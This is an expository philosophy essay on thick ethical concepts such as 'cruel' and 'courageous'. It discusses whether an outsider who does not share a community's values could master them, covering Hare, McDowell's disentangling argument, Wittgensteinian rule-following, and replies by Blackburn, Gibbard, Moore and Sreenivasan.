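# Can thick ethical concepts be mastered without sharing the values behind them?

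## What are thick ethical concepts, and what counts as mastering one?

Thick ethical concepts, such as cruel, courageous, rude and chaste, both describe and evaluate a person or an action. Thin concepts, such as good, wrong and ought, evaluate with little or no description. A listener who hears only that Max did something good learns that the speaker approves, but almost nothing about what Max did. If the speaker calls the act courageous, the listener also learns that Max faced some risk. If the speaker calls it rude, Max probably gave offence, and if the speaker calls it cruel, somebody stood to suffer.

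The term "thick ethical concept" comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he seems to have adapted it from "thick description", Gilbert Ryle's phrase, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz took up for accounts of behaviour that include its cultural meaning. The distinction between thin and thick concepts is older than the term. In 1952, R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher who had taught Williams, separated "primarily" from "secondarily" evaluative words, and his examples closely match what people now call thin and thick.

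Most of the interest in these concepts comes from the fact that a word like "cruel" appears to be both factual and evaluative. They also raise the question of whether a person who lacks the values behind a thick concept could still apply it correctly. Williams and, before him, John McDowell argued that someone who ignored those values altogether could not, and philosophers have disputed the argument since McDowell published it in 1981.

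It is unclear exactly which concepts count as thick. Eklund (2011), in *What are Thick Concepts?*, points out that if a mixture of description and evaluation were enough, any compound of "good" with a descriptive word would be thick, though nobody counts such compounds as thick. Scanlon (2003), in *Thickness and Theory*, repeats Samuel Scheffler's observation that moral theorists also work with concepts such as consent, well-being and the right to privacy, which have plenty of empirical content, so the difference between thick and thin may be one of degree. The question about competence still arises, since cruelty and courage are thick on any account.

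### Guided by the world and guiding action

Williams characterised thick concepts as both "world-guided" and "action-guiding" in their application. How the world is determines whether the concept applies, and its applying often gives someone a reason to act. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, illustrates both features with infidelity. Someone who accuses a person of infidelity has to withdraw the accusation on learning that the person broke no agreement. If the accusation stands, it characteristically gives people reasons to act. Williams adds that other reasons may outweigh these, so a cruel act could still be the thing to do in some dreadful situation.

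This seems right as a description of cruelty or infidelity. But Williams also meant it to distinguish thick concepts from thin ones, and Eklund doubts that it does. Whether an act is good surely depends on what the world is like too. A moral realist, who believes in objective values, will say that good is guided by the world of values, and a utilitarian will say that it is guided by how much happiness the act produces. Eklund considers the reply that only thick concepts depend on the world in *descriptive* respects, but rejects it because, on many theories, a purely descriptive phrase could ascribe goodness itself. Eklund concludes that thickness is a matter of a concept's relation to other, descriptive concepts, not a special kind of contact with descriptive facts.

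Scanlon has a different worry about the term "world-guided". Williams thinks that people must grasp the evaluative point of a thick concept (what its users admire or condemn by means of it, and why) to trace where it applies. If so, the world alone does not guide the concept's use, and "world-guided" implies less objectivity than it seemed to. Scanlon suggests that a concept is thick because its evaluative idea is rich. On this view, betrayal and honour have more empirical content than right and wrong because they reflect the character of particular social worlds, while right and wrong are abstract and comparatively empty. This is probably closer to what Williams was after, but it builds into the definition part of what he and McDowell needed to prove, that the evaluative point gives the concept its shape. For the question about competence, it is safer to assume only that using a thick concept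 involves both substantial description and evaluation, however the two are joined. It is also disputed whether the evaluation belongs to the word's meaning at all. *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (2020) found that speakers could cancel the evaluation in positive thick words but not in negative ones.

### Hare's two-part account

Hare had a simple explanation of how a concept could both be guided by the world and guide action. It is easier to state using the term "extension", which means everything to which a concept correctly applies. The extension of "cruel" includes every cruel act and person, even those nobody has noticed. Two different concepts can have the same extension, as water and H2O do.

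Cognitivists hold that evaluative judgements express beliefs, which are true or false. Non-cognitivists hold that they mainly express attitudes, such as approval or desire, which are neither. Hare was a prescriptivist, a kind of non-cognitivist who thinks evaluative language works somewhat like commands. Thick words seem to pose a problem for non-cognitivism because "that was cruel" sounds like a report, and someone can refute it by pointing to the facts.

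Hare answered by distinguishing two kinds of meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, a statement has prescriptive meaning if it entails at least one imperative, perhaps with the help of factual premises. It has descriptive meaning to the extent that factual conditions for its correct use define what it means. A thick word has both kinds of meaning. In Williams's paraphrase of this analysis, a speaker who applies a thick word of condemnation ascribes a certain character to an act and adds that one ought not to do acts of that character. "That was cruel" would then mean something like "that act caused suffering in a particular way, and nobody ought to cause suffering in that way."

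On this view, the descriptive part alone settles what the word applies to, and the prescriptive part is added afterwards. In Williams's image, the concept is steered round the world by its descriptive content and has a prescriptive flag attached. So every thick concept could have a descriptive equivalent, a non-evaluative description that applies to exactly the same things. Someone could learn the description for "cruel" and sort acts into cruel and not cruel without any interest in why people mind cruelty. Hare conceded, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* reports, that English seldom has a ready-made neutral word of this kind, but he thought one was always possible. A speaker can approximate one by putting "rude" in scare quotes.

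Producing an equivalent is hard. Philippa Foot proposed in 1958 that behaviour is rude when it causes offence by indicating lack of respect, though her aim was to show that an evaluation could follow from a description. Eklund asks whether the behaviour must cause actual offence or *justifiable* offence. If the offence must be actual, the description does not fit the right acts, since an insult is still rude when its target is too thick-skinned to mind. Requiring justifiable offence gives a better fit, but "justifiable" is itself an evaluative word. This one failure proves little against Hare, who needs only the possibility of an equivalent, because a cleverer or much longer description might succeed.

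Philosophers on both sides generally accept a weaker principle, supervenience, on which there is no evaluative difference without some non-evaluative difference. If two acts match in every non-evaluative respect, including their motives, setting and history, then one cannot be cruel and the other not. Hare (1963), in *Freedom and reason*, defended a related demand of consistency, that whoever makes a judgement about one case is committed to making it about relevantly similar cases. Supervenience does not imply that thick concepts have descriptive equivalents of the kind Hare's account requires. It implies only that any cruel act differs in some non-evaluative way from any act that is not cruel. These differences may vary from one pair of acts to the next, and they need not share a pattern that anybody could state or learn.

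Hare's account is the main target of McDowell's argument, but not all non-cognitivists accept it. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, notes that Allan Gibbard and Simon Blackburn, two of the best-known later non-cognitivists, reject the two-part analysis. An objection could therefore defeat Hare's account without defeating theirs.

### Insiders and two kinds of outsider

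The evaluative outlook behind a thick concept consists of the concerns and values that give a community's members a reason to have the concept. An insider uses the concept and shares the outlook. Someone who does not share the outlook could be either of two kinds of outsider. A sympathetic outsider, such as Moore's anthropologist or historian, understands the concept's evaluative point. A detached outsider makes no attempt to understand that point and tries to predict the concept's use from non-evaluative features alone.

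Williams thinks the sympathetic outsider can report how the locals use the word, anticipate their next use of it, and even join in their discussions, but the concept may still not be the outsider's own. He compares a school whose pupils have private slang for its buildings and might call one of them "Weeds". A visitor cannot properly say "Robertson is at Weeds", because only members of the school may talk that way, but the visitor can say that Smith said so and that what Smith said is true. The comparison is imperfect, as Williams admits, because the visitor has another name for the building, whereas the observer of an alien ethical concept has no independent word that picks out just the same things. It still shows how a person could recognise correct uses of a word while declining to use it.

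McDowell makes the same allowance. In the passage that Blomberg quotes, he says an outsider need have no difficulty predicting a community's use of a virtue word without sharing its admiration for the virtue. But he finds it implausible that the outsider could do this "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". His doubt is therefore about the detached outsider, who makes no such attempt. Summaries that speak only of people who "don't share the values" tend to blur the distinction between these two kinds of outsider.

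In his reply, Hare imagines a hard-bitten person who can recognise the qualities that others call kind but does not esteem them. When this person meets somebody whose qualities are slightly different, he predicts that others will esteem them too and use the word "kind". Hare sees no difficulty in that, and there may be none. But the prediction depends on a belief about what other people will esteem. If that belief rests on some grasp of what they value in kindness, Hare has described a sympathetic outsider, and neither McDowell nor Williams would object. If it rests only on a resemblance between the old qualities and the new, Hare has assumed that somebody with no such grasp could tell which resemblances matter.

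### Four things a competent user can do

Competence comes apart in a similar way. A person might be able to

- sort familiar cases, the ones that teachers and parents use as examples;
- sort new cases that differ from the examples in unforeseen ways;
- correct an insider who has misapplied the concept;
- use the concept to guide their own conduct.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of McDowell's phrase, mastery of an extension means applying the word correctly in new cases and recognising errors in its use. Applying it correctly in familiar cases is not enough, since someone could do that from a memorised list. Acting on the concept goes beyond mastery in this sense, and it is disputed whether someone can do one without the other.

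Correcting mistakes belongs on the list as a separate item because predicting what insiders will say differs from getting the answer right. When insiders are wrong, a perfect predictor repeats their error. Scanlon discusses the adviser in Williams's later work, who helps someone see that a plan would be cowardly or would not really be kind. Such advice can be a discovery for the person who receives it. Scanlon also imagines a "woodenly conventional" user of thick concepts, which Williams's view allows for. This user shares the outlook and handles the stock examples but cannot apply the concepts beyond them, so being an insider does not guarantee mastery either.

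Suppose a detached outsider is trying to learn the concept "cruel". After watching people condemn the torture of animals and the bullying of small children, the outsider decides that an act is cruel if it knowingly causes distress. This rule fits the familiar cases, but then a father refuses his daughter sweets before dinner, knowing that she will cry, and nobody calls it cruel. The outsider adds an exception for distress that benefits the sufferer. The revised rule still counts teasing as cruel when it causes a little discomfort and benefits nobody much, yet a joke about a friend's terrible singing is usually affectionate. The same joke may well be cruel on the evening after a failed audition. Refusing the sweets can also be cruel, if the father gives them to the other children and leaves his daughter out because he enjoys seeing her upset.

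The dying patient is a harder case because insiders themselves disagree. The truth will distress her and may come too late to help her medically. A doctor who announces it in a corridor between appointments could be acting cruelly, and so could a family that keeps it from her for weeks while she repeatedly asks what is wrong. A sympathetic outsider can understand that people who condemn cruelty care about how one person treats another's suffering, and particularly about indifference to it or pleasure in it. The outsider can then ask what the patient wants to know, who will stay with her afterwards, and whose comfort the family is protecting by keeping quiet. The answers might even allow the outsider to correct an insider. If her son says that telling her would be cruel, it may be fair to reply that she has already guessed and that the silence leaves her alone with the knowledge.

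These cases show what a successful rule would have to account for, but they don't show that the detached outsider must fail. The rule had only two clauses, and one with many more might do better.

Using a concept to guide one's own conduct is different from judging cases or explaining them. A doctor who counts "that would be cruel" as a reason will sit down, close the door and take the time. Another doctor might judge all these cases correctly and explain to students exactly why it is cruel to break the news in the corridor, but still do it because the clinic is running late.

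### Three ways of not sharing an outlook

"Without sharing the outlook" can therefore mean three things. A person may fail to endorse it, as a historian of duelling can understand the point of calling a man dishonoured but think the whole code of honour is bad. A person may fail to understand it, as the detached outsider does by design. Or a person may fail to be moved by it, like the doctor in the corridor, who would sincerely agree that cruelty is bad. These failings can occur separately. For example, a novice in a religious order may endorse chastity on trust, and try hard to live by it, before understanding much about its purpose.

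Whether thick concepts can be mastered without sharing the values behind them may differ in each case. McDowell and Williams both allow that someone who doesn't endorse a concept can still apply it to new cases. They deny that someone who doesn't understand its point at all could do this, which is the claim their critics dispute. Whether someone could accurately see what is cruel or kind and remain unmoved depends on how perception and motivation are connected, and an argument about predicting which words other people will use doesn't settle that.

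## How does the disentangling argument run?

### From a seminar to a published argument

In a note to *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams recalls first hearing the idea behind the argument in the 1950s, in a seminar that Philippa Foot gave with the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. The idea was that a person might be unable to pick up an evaluative concept without sharing its evaluative interest. Blomberg quotes Williams's description of this as "basically a Wittgensteinian idea", after the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. This version is stronger than anything Williams or McDowell later defended, since both allow that a sympathetic outsider can follow a concept's use.

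It is also in slight tension with Foot's own account of rudeness. If "causes offence by indicating lack of respect" is free of evaluation, an outsider with no interest in manners could use that description to identify at least some rude behaviour.

McDowell turned the idea into an argument in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). The paper appeared in a Routledge collection on Wittgenstein, followed by a reply from Simon Blackburn. His "Virtue and Reason" (1979) had already set out much of the material on rules that the later paper relies on. Neither paper uses the phrase "thick concept". Williams later connected his term with McDowell's argument, but some critics, including Gerald Lang, discuss the 1981 paper without making the connection.

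### The community and the observer

McDowell starts from a two-part explanation like Hare's, in which competent speakers detect a feature that is there whatever anyone values and also tend to take a certain attitude to whatever has it. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* illustrates this with the word *gopa*, used by the Kumi, a tribe Allan Gibbard invented. The Kumi see that somebody has killed a member of another group in the face of danger, conclude that the act is *gopa*, and then glory in it. A visitor could learn to identify *gopa* acts without glorying in them or having any idea why anyone would.

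McDowell asks whether every evaluative concept could be like that. He imagines a "reasonably cohesive moral community" with its own conception of some virtue. The community presumably has to be cohesive because otherwise there would be no settled use to predict. A detached outsider observes which acts the members admire and imitate, and when they do and don't apply the word for the virtue. The outsider then has to predict whether they would apply it to new acts. The outsider need not admire anything, but must also make no attempt to understand what the members admire.

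McDowell takes this restriction from the explanation he is attacking, though it may look unfair because a sensible anthropologist would use every clue available. On that explanation, speakers first detect a feature and then admire it, so they could detect it without admiring it, and so could anyone else with the right senses and enough patience. But if the observer has to grasp what the members see in these acts just to tell which acts they are, then the members' admiration was already helping them sort the acts.

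### The argument in three steps

The short version of the argument, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, goes as follows.

1. If a thick concept consists of a descriptive equivalent plus an attitude, a detached outsider could in principle master its extension.
2. A detached outsider could not master its extension, even in principle.
3. So the concept does not consist of a descriptive equivalent plus an attitude.

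The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute has to be about whether they are true. The phrase "in principle" is essential to both. A real anthropologist might easily spend two years failing to work out which acts a community calls honourable, and nothing would follow about the concept. McDowell needs a failure that would persist even with more time, a richer vocabulary and better instruments.

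He also can't restrict the argument to descriptions that insiders would recognise as what they mean. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, because the meaning of the word doesn't reveal it. Psychologists might likewise discover a descriptive equivalent for "cruel" that no user of the word expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the first premise covers such discoveries, so the second premise has to exclude them too. This makes the argument considerably harder to defend. The fact that speakers can't define "cruel" in neutral words is decent evidence that its meaning contains no neutral definition, but much weaker evidence that no descriptive equivalent could be discovered.

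When McDowell introduces the observer, he supports the second premise with a rhetorical question, asking whether it is at all plausible that one can always isolate the feature. Croom tries to support it further with an example. Suppose courage is strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who wants to read in peace in a room full of crying babies might show plenty of both by slapping them into silence, but nobody would call that courageous. If someone adds that the determination must not be foolish or derogatory, Croom replies that this condition is itself evaluative.

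The example refutes that description of courage, but the description was crude and left out danger. An outsider who added "at serious risk to oneself" would exclude the man with the babies without making a value judgment. The new version would no doubt face counterexamples too, as the outsider's rule about cruelty did, but repeated failures only make the second premise more credible without establishing it.

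### From the outsider to non-cognitivism

McDowell wanted to refute non-cognitivism, but the three steps alone do not do that. They rule out one account of thick concepts, which a non-cognitivist could give up. Blomberg complains that many writers present the argument as if it stopped there, which makes it look silly. On Blomberg's reading, McDowell also has a reason why non-cognitivists need that account.

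Using "red" consistently means applying it to things that are alike in colour, and Hare thought that moral words work similarly. On his view, the speaker's approval attaches to the whole kind of behaviour that "courageous" describes, so moral judgements can be consistent or inconsistent with one another. McDowell argues that if there is no such kind, non-cognitivists struggle to explain why calling an act courageous is making a judgement at all, rather than "a kind of sounding off".

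Blomberg's reconstruction makes this explicit. In what follows, applying a concept "genuinely" means using it to make a judgement that can be correct or mistaken. A "natural kind" is a class of things whose resemblance to one another has a place in a scientific picture of the world.

1. People apply at least some moral concepts genuinely.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, anyone who applies a concept genuinely picks out a natural kind with it.
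3. If people pick out a natural kind with a concept, a detached outsider could in principle master its extension.
4. There is at least one genuinely applied moral concept whose extension a detached outsider could not master, even in principle.
5. So people do not pick out a natural kind with that concept (from 3 and 4).
6. So if non-cognitivism is true, people do not apply that concept genuinely (from 2 and 5).
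7. But they do apply it genuinely, so non-cognitivism is false.

Blomberg notes that McDowell never gives an example of the natural kinds he has in mind. If they are only the kinds that scientists work with, such as gold or electrons, non-cognitivists have no reason to accept the second premise, because people genuinely apply "chair" and chairs are not a natural kind in that sense. The premise is more tempting if a natural kind is any pattern that one can describe without evaluating. Corresponding to a natural kind is then much the same as having a descriptive equivalent, and the longer argument is worth discussing on this reading.

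The fourth premise requires only one thick concept without a descriptive equivalent, while Hare has to hold that *every* thick concept has one. Blomberg therefore puts the burden of proof on Hare, though he thinks the two sides mostly rely on intuitions about what the observer could do.

### The pupil who adds 2

McDowell supported his intuition with an example from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher tells a pupil to start at 2 and keep adding 2. The pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008. When the teacher objects, the pupil is baffled and insists that they are going on in the same way.

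McDowell questions the common idea that understanding "add 2" means having a mental mechanism that produces the right numbers, apart from the odd lapse of attention. He asks what evidence anyone could have for it. At any moment the pupil has written down a finite number of terms, and perhaps said "Look, I'm adding 2 each time". All of that is compatible with the pupil writing 1004 after 1000. If that happened, and the pupil could not be brought to see a mistake, it would show that the supposed mechanism had not been guiding the earlier answers either.

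McDowell accepts that everyone is rightly confident that ordinary pupils will write 1002 after 1000. His claim is about where that confidence comes from, so he says the argument is not scepticism about other minds. Inserting a mechanism between the evidence and the pupils' future answers adds nothing, because the evidence no more reveals the mechanism than it reveals the answers. Looking inward doesn't help either. The pupil who writes 1004 could have sincerely said beforehand, "I know that I won't go wrong," because to someone whose use of a rule has diverged from other people's, everyone else seems to be making the mistake.

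Croom considers several accounts of what the mental state could contain. It can't contain a list of all the answers, because there are infinitely many. A short list followed by "and so on" helps only someone who already knows how to go on, and a further rule for interpreting "and so on" would raise the same difficulty. The state might instead be a causal disposition to give certain answers. But if whatever the pupil is disposed to write counts as following the pupil's rule, the pupil can never get it wrong, so the disposition hardly amounts to a rule.

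McDowell takes his explanation of why people apply words in the same way from the American philosopher Stanley Cavell. People learn a word in a few contexts and then project it into others. They mostly project it in the same way because they share "routes of interest and feeling", a sense of humour, and a sense of "what is similar to what else", but nothing guarantees that they will. McDowell admits that this thought can bring on a kind of vertigo, because these shared responses seem too weak a basis for arithmetic. He thinks the picture of rules as rails, laid down in advance of anything people do, is a myth people use to console themselves.

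McDowell then applies this to concepts that give rise to hard cases. Suppose two people disagree about whether an act was cruel, and when they run out of arguments, one says, "You simply aren't seeing it." A philosopher who thinks of rules as rails will say that either this conviction rests on a universal formula for cruelty, which would settle the matter if someone could state it, or there is no fact to be right about and the two are merely deciding what to say. McDowell rejects this choice. The formula looked safer than an appeal to "seeing it" because applying it, like applying "add 2", seemed not to depend on people's responses. But "add 2" also depends on shared responses, only less visibly, so the concept of cruelty is not discredited by depending on them openly.

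McDowell also points out that children learn such a concept from a handful of examples and some talk about why each one counts. It is remarkable that they can then go on to new cases. Supposing that they learn a formula does not make it less remarkable, because they would have to guess, from the same few examples, a formula that no adult has ever managed to state. McDowell prefers to say that the teaching alters the child's sensitivity to certain similarities. That is plausible, though it leaves open what the similarities are. People can recognise a family likeness without being able to describe it, even though it may consist in the shape of a nose. Similarly, a sensitivity that nobody can put into words might be a sensitivity to some non-evaluative pattern. Whether there is such a pattern for cruelty is the separate question of shapelessness.

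### Lang's objection

In 2001 Gerald Lang objected that relying on Wittgenstein could undermine McDowell's argument, because the point about the pupil applies to every concept, including purely descriptive ones. Suppose a detached outsider has worked out that the Kumi have so far said *gopa* when, and only when, somebody killed a member of another group in the face of danger. In the next case, the Kumi might still use the word in a way that seems to the outsider to change the rule but seems to them to follow it. So having the right description would not guarantee mastery of the extension. McDowell's first premise is that it would, and without that premise the outsider's failure is no sign that the description is missing. Blomberg agrees that the material on rules seems to undermine this premise, even if it supports the claim that the outsider fails, and therefore sets Wittgenstein aside when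 reconstructing the argument.

Croom replies that Lang has misread McDowell. According to Croom, McDowell holds only that if disentangling a concept is possible, outsiders should in principle be able to master its extension, not that an ability to disentangle the concept brings mastery with it. This reply does not seem to help, because the claim Croom attributes to McDowell is very nearly the one Lang denies, and Croom gives no further reason to believe it.

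McDowell could do better by pointing to how much the outsider shares with the community. The outsider is a human being with a human upbringing, and applies "red", "kill" and "add 2" to new cases much as the Kumi do. The outsider lacks only a grip on the community's special concerns, and so could follow a description in ordinary words as well as anybody. This doesn't absolutely guarantee that the outsider will go on as the Kumi do, but the Kumi have no such guarantee about one another either. The first premise survives if it is understood in this way.

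But if shared human responses are enough for an outsider to keep using ordinary descriptive words correctly, the story of the pupil can't explain why a *thick* concept would be beyond the outsider's reach. The obstacle has to be specific to thick concepts. Their users would have to be responding to similarities that only someone who understands what they care about can see. Wittgenstein makes this easier to believe by undermining the assumption that any consistent use of a word must rest on a neutral rule, but he does not show that cruelty or courage lacks one. So the material on rules is less useful for proving that the outsider fails than for answering the objection to McDowell that, without a neutral rule, people would just be venting their feelings.

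### How non-cognitivists can escape

As McDowell acknowledges, the argument does not apply to two early non-cognitivists, the British philosopher A. J. Ayer and the American philosopher Charles Stevenson, because they deny that people genuinely apply moral concepts at all. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*, Ayer came to non-cognitivism because his positivism left no room for irreducibly normative properties that experience could not verify, whereas Stevenson began by observing how people make ethical claims. Ayer called moral concepts "pseudo-concepts" and thought moral judgements were not open to argument. Stevenson thought that people resolve conflicts of interest by persuasion, using methods that are neither rational nor irrational.

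This saves non-cognitivism from the argument but creates a serious problem, which thick concepts make especially obvious. Suppose the dying patient's son learns that she has already guessed the truth, and takes back his claim that telling her would be cruel. He seems to have responded to a reason. Anyone who holds that his use of "cruel" could not be correct or incorrect has to explain away that appearance, which most later non-cognitivists have not wanted to do.

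Hare accepts that moral terms are genuinely applied and that they can be used consistently only if they pick out a descriptive kind. He says that an outsider who doesn't share the values behind such a term would still master it, as his hard-bitten speaker does with the word "kind".

Blackburn and Gibbard reject the second premise of the longer argument, that for a non-cognitivist genuine use requires a natural kind. Blackburn agrees that ethics needs some notion of going on in the same way, but he does not demand that everything people react to alike be of one kind. In a passage that Blomberg quotes, he says instead that "it worries us if we cannot draw distinctions when we react differently." Someone who laughs at the joke about a friend's singing on Monday and calls it cruel on Friday can point to the failed audition in between. That difference does not show that Friday's joke has anything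 in common with every other cruel act. Blomberg observes that Blackburn has replaced a demand with a worry, and a shared kind with the weaker principle of supervenience. Both Blackburn and Gibbard add a partly evolutionary story about why people came to care about this sort of consistency.

This requirement may not be enough for genuine judgement. Taken literally, it is very easy to meet, because any two actual events differ in some respect. The joker could say that one joke came on a Monday and the other on a Friday, but nobody would accept this, since the day of the week has nothing to do with cruelty. So Blackburn needs *relevant* differences, and a way to settle which ones are relevant. He can say that people's concerns settle this, which is a natural answer for a non-cognitivist. Somebody who cares how the friend feels will treat the audition as relevant, but not the day of the week.

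It is also close to what McDowell took from Wittgenstein. If people can apply a concept consistently when only shared responses underlie the practice, a non-cognitivist can accept this as readily as anyone, and the threat that moral talk will collapse into "sounding off" is much weaker. McDowell would probably answer that the responses are ways of seeing what is there, and that trying to explain them from outside the practice is a mistake. Blackburn and Gibbard think a naturalist has to explain moral thought from outside. The two sides still disagree, but no longer about what a detached outsider could predict.

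Gibbard's treatment of "lewd" shows how a non-cognitivist can even expect the outsider to fail. On his view, someone who calls an act lewd means that it passes certain limits and therefore warrants a particular kind of shocked censure. The word's meaning does not specify where the limits lie. Speakers are guided partly by the features of the act and partly by their feelings about what such acts warrant. Croom objects that Gibbard still separates description from evaluation and so fares no better than Hare. But McDowell's argument counts against separating the two only if the description alone fixes what the word applies to, and Gibbard denies that it does. An outsider who ignored the censure would miss part of what guides the word's use.

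### What survives as a claim about mastery

The argument therefore does not refute non-cognitivism. It works against Hare if the outsider would fail, but Blackburn and Gibbard can avoid it without giving up much. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Thick Evaluation*, even Simon Kirchin, who believes that thick concepts can't be separated into components, judges the argument inconclusive.

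The claim about the outsider doesn't depend on the refutation, though. Gibbard finds it plausible that a detached outsider could not master some evaluative concepts, and Blackburn accepts it outright, so the claim is compatible with almost any view about whether moral judgements express beliefs. Blackburn's examples are "funny", "gross" and "divine", but he thinks "cruel" and "courageous" do have a descriptive shape.

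This difference between concepts matters more for mastery than it did for non-cognitivism. McDowell needed only one concept that an outsider could not master to challenge Hare, but we can't infer from one such concept that the others are like it. Even if an outsider can't master "gross", they might be able to master "cruel", and they can plainly master *gopa* as Gibbard describes it. The argument therefore can't establish for all thick concepts at once that people who ignore their point can't master them. That has to be argued concept by concept, or from some general reason why concepts that serve a community's concerns should lack a neutral pattern.

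The usual focus on prediction tends to hide a point in McDowell's favour, which is that the outsider's evidence consists of what insiders say, and insiders make mistakes. They call a surgeon cruel before learning that no anaesthetic was available, or fail to notice that a family joke has been hurting someone for years. A descriptive equivalent would have to fit the *correct* uses, so the outsider must discard the wrong ones before looking for a pattern. Insiders can often tell which uses are wrong because they know what the word is for. A detached outsider could catch many errors by waiting to see which judgements insiders later withdraw. But this would miss mistakes that nobody in the community has noticed yet, whereas a sympathetic outsider might notice one on a first visit.

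## Is it enough to understand a concept's point, or must one share it?

### What Williams asks of his observer

In two consecutive sentences of *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams seems to give opposite answers. He warns against assuming that we could see how people apply an evaluative concept to new cases without sharing the perspective that gives it its point. He then says that an insightful observer can anticipate the concept's use without sharing the users' values. He reconciles the two by requiring the observer to "grasp imaginatively" the concept's evaluative point. Someone studying a community that prizes chastity has to get some idea of what its members see in it, but need not think they are right.

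Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, finds a similar ambiguity in Williams's note about Foot and Murdoch's seminar. Sharing a concept's "evaluative interest" could mean sincerely making the evaluation the concept expresses, or having some more general interest behind it. A person who sees nothing wrong with sex before marriage may still care about loyalty and self-control, and on the more general reading that could be enough. Kirchin thinks Williams's main text favours this reading.

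Williams later called the observer's position the "ethnographic stance". *Internalism From the Ethnographic Stance* (2025) describes it as imaginatively inhabiting a conceptual and motivational perspective without endorsing it. Inhabiting a motivational perspective is quite demanding, because the observer has to imagine being moved by the insiders' reasons as well as know what they are. Williams says only that it is certainly possible, and very plausible, that some ethical concepts require this of an observer.

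### Hare's hard-bitten speaker

Hare offered his hard-bitten person, who predicts whom others will call kind without esteeming kindness, as a counterexample to what he called a "very weak argument". It counts only against the claim that one must share the evaluation, a claim McDowell and Williams both reject. Blomberg adds that Hare assumes what his opponents dispute, namely that "kind" has a descriptive sense from which the speaker can extrapolate and that the qualities people esteem are purely descriptive. In Hare's defence, the idea Williams remembered from the seminar did require sharing the evaluation, at least on its most natural reading, so Hare may have been answering a claim that people had actually made.

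The example also doesn't show how the speaker makes his predictions. Suppose he works in an office where everyone calls Anna kind because she brings soup to sick colleagues. Rita starts bringing soup too, and mentions it at every meeting. Tom never brings anyone anything, but he quietly warns a trainee about a serious mistake in her report before her manager reads it. Rita's behaviour looks much more like Anna's, yet the office will probably call Tom kind and have doubts about Rita.

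The speaker could predict this as a sympathetic outsider, who knows that people value concern for others for their own sake, or as a detached outsider, who relies on a long list of neutral features such as who knew what and who stood to gain. Hare says only that the new person has qualities "very like" the old ones, which fits either explanation.

His upbringing makes the case even less decisive. He presumably grew up among people who told him to be kind, and has sometimes been glad when others were kind to him. He can stop valuing kindness without forgetting any of this. So even if he never made a wrong prediction, we could not conclude that someone without his background would do as well.

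### Blomberg's objection to the middle position

McDowell and Williams face a harder problem. They want the sympathetic outsider to grasp a concept's point without accepting the evaluation. But if this meant knowing a descriptive equivalent, a detached outsider could learn the same description, and the argument against Hare would fail. Blomberg complains that the difference between accepting an evaluation and grasping a concept's point is unclear. He thinks that, without an explanation of this difference, Hare had some excuse for supposing that his opponents required outsiders to accept the evaluation.

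In later work, Moore distinguishes an engaged grasp of a concept from a disengaged one. Someone with a disengaged grasp can recognise when the concept applies and understand what other people say with it. Someone with an engaged grasp is also ready to use the concept in their own thinking and in how they live. Moore's example is the Sabbath. A historian who is not Jewish might know which activities count as forbidden work, and might catch an observant neighbour's mistake. But she does not keep the Sabbath, and the fact that it is Saturday gives her no reason to leave her car at home.

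Moore had already argued that nobody can use a thick concept without taking on practical commitments. He suggested that an outsider who recognises other people's ethical knowledge is like someone who mentions a word without using it. He also offered a comparison with tense. Before 1969, people knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew this, and how, but we can no longer truly make their judgement because we live at a later time. Similarly, an outsider may see that insiders are right to call someone chaste, given the facts and their concept, without being able to make that judgement. Moore admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because we can still *make* the judgement about the moon, though it would now be false, whereas the outsider can't make the ethical judgement at all, except when playing a role.

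The comparison with mentioning a word also has a limit. Someone can mention the word "chaste" without knowing what it means, but an outsider who has to decide whether the word applies to a new case needs to think about the case as an insider would. An outsider with a disengaged grasp of the concept therefore still thinks with it, but is free to ignore it in their own life.

Moore's distinction deals with only half of Blomberg's complaint. Neither the sympathetic outsider nor the detached outsider is ready to live by the concept, so the distinction does not explain what the sympathetic outsider has that the detached one lacks.

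### Sreenivasan on understanding values one rejects

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can understand an ethical outlook without accepting most of it. Kirchin traces this view to Susan Hurley and Donald Davidson. Davidson thought interpreters of an unknown language have to assume that its speakers are mostly right. If the speakers say a certain word whenever it rains, an interpreter will guess it means rain, but the guess is reasonable only if they aren't usually wrong about the weather. A translation that made most of their remarks false would probably be a bad one.

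Hurley applied this reasoning to ethics. Suppose an anthropologist translates a word as "just" and then finds that nearly everything her hosts apply it to strikes her as monstrous. She should start to wonder whether the word means "just". If understanding an outlook always requires finding it largely true, nobody can be a sympathetic outsider to one they mostly reject.

Gopal Sreenivasan replied in 2001 in defense of anthropologists, who often say they understand ethical outlooks they believe to be largely false. He describes a language with many thick terms that are alien to the interpreter. An interpreter who followed Davidson's rules could not interpret this language, but Sreenivasan argues that Davidson has no good grounds for calling it meaningless. The interpreter can correctly state in her own language what would make a sentence true and still believe the sentence is false.

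If calling a killing *gopa*, in Kumi, includes saying that it was glorious, then a visitor who sees nothing glorious in killing outsiders will think every claim that something is *gopa* is false, without misunderstanding any of them. This case is easier than many real ones, because the visitor can state the description separately from the claim of glory. But people can understand what would make a sentence true without believing it even when they can't separate its meaning in this way, as atheists do with "this water is holy".

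Williams makes a related point about magic. Someone might correctly follow all the local criteria for saying that a person has used magical influence, even though no such claim is true. So a person can follow a practice faultlessly while thinking the whole of it mistaken. Williams is less willing to say this about ethics. He sees no need to suppose that insiders' judgements imply some general claim about what is "all right" that an outsider would deny, so his observer can often accept that the judgements are true. Sreenivasan's interpreter may think them false, but both philosophers allow that the outsider understands them.

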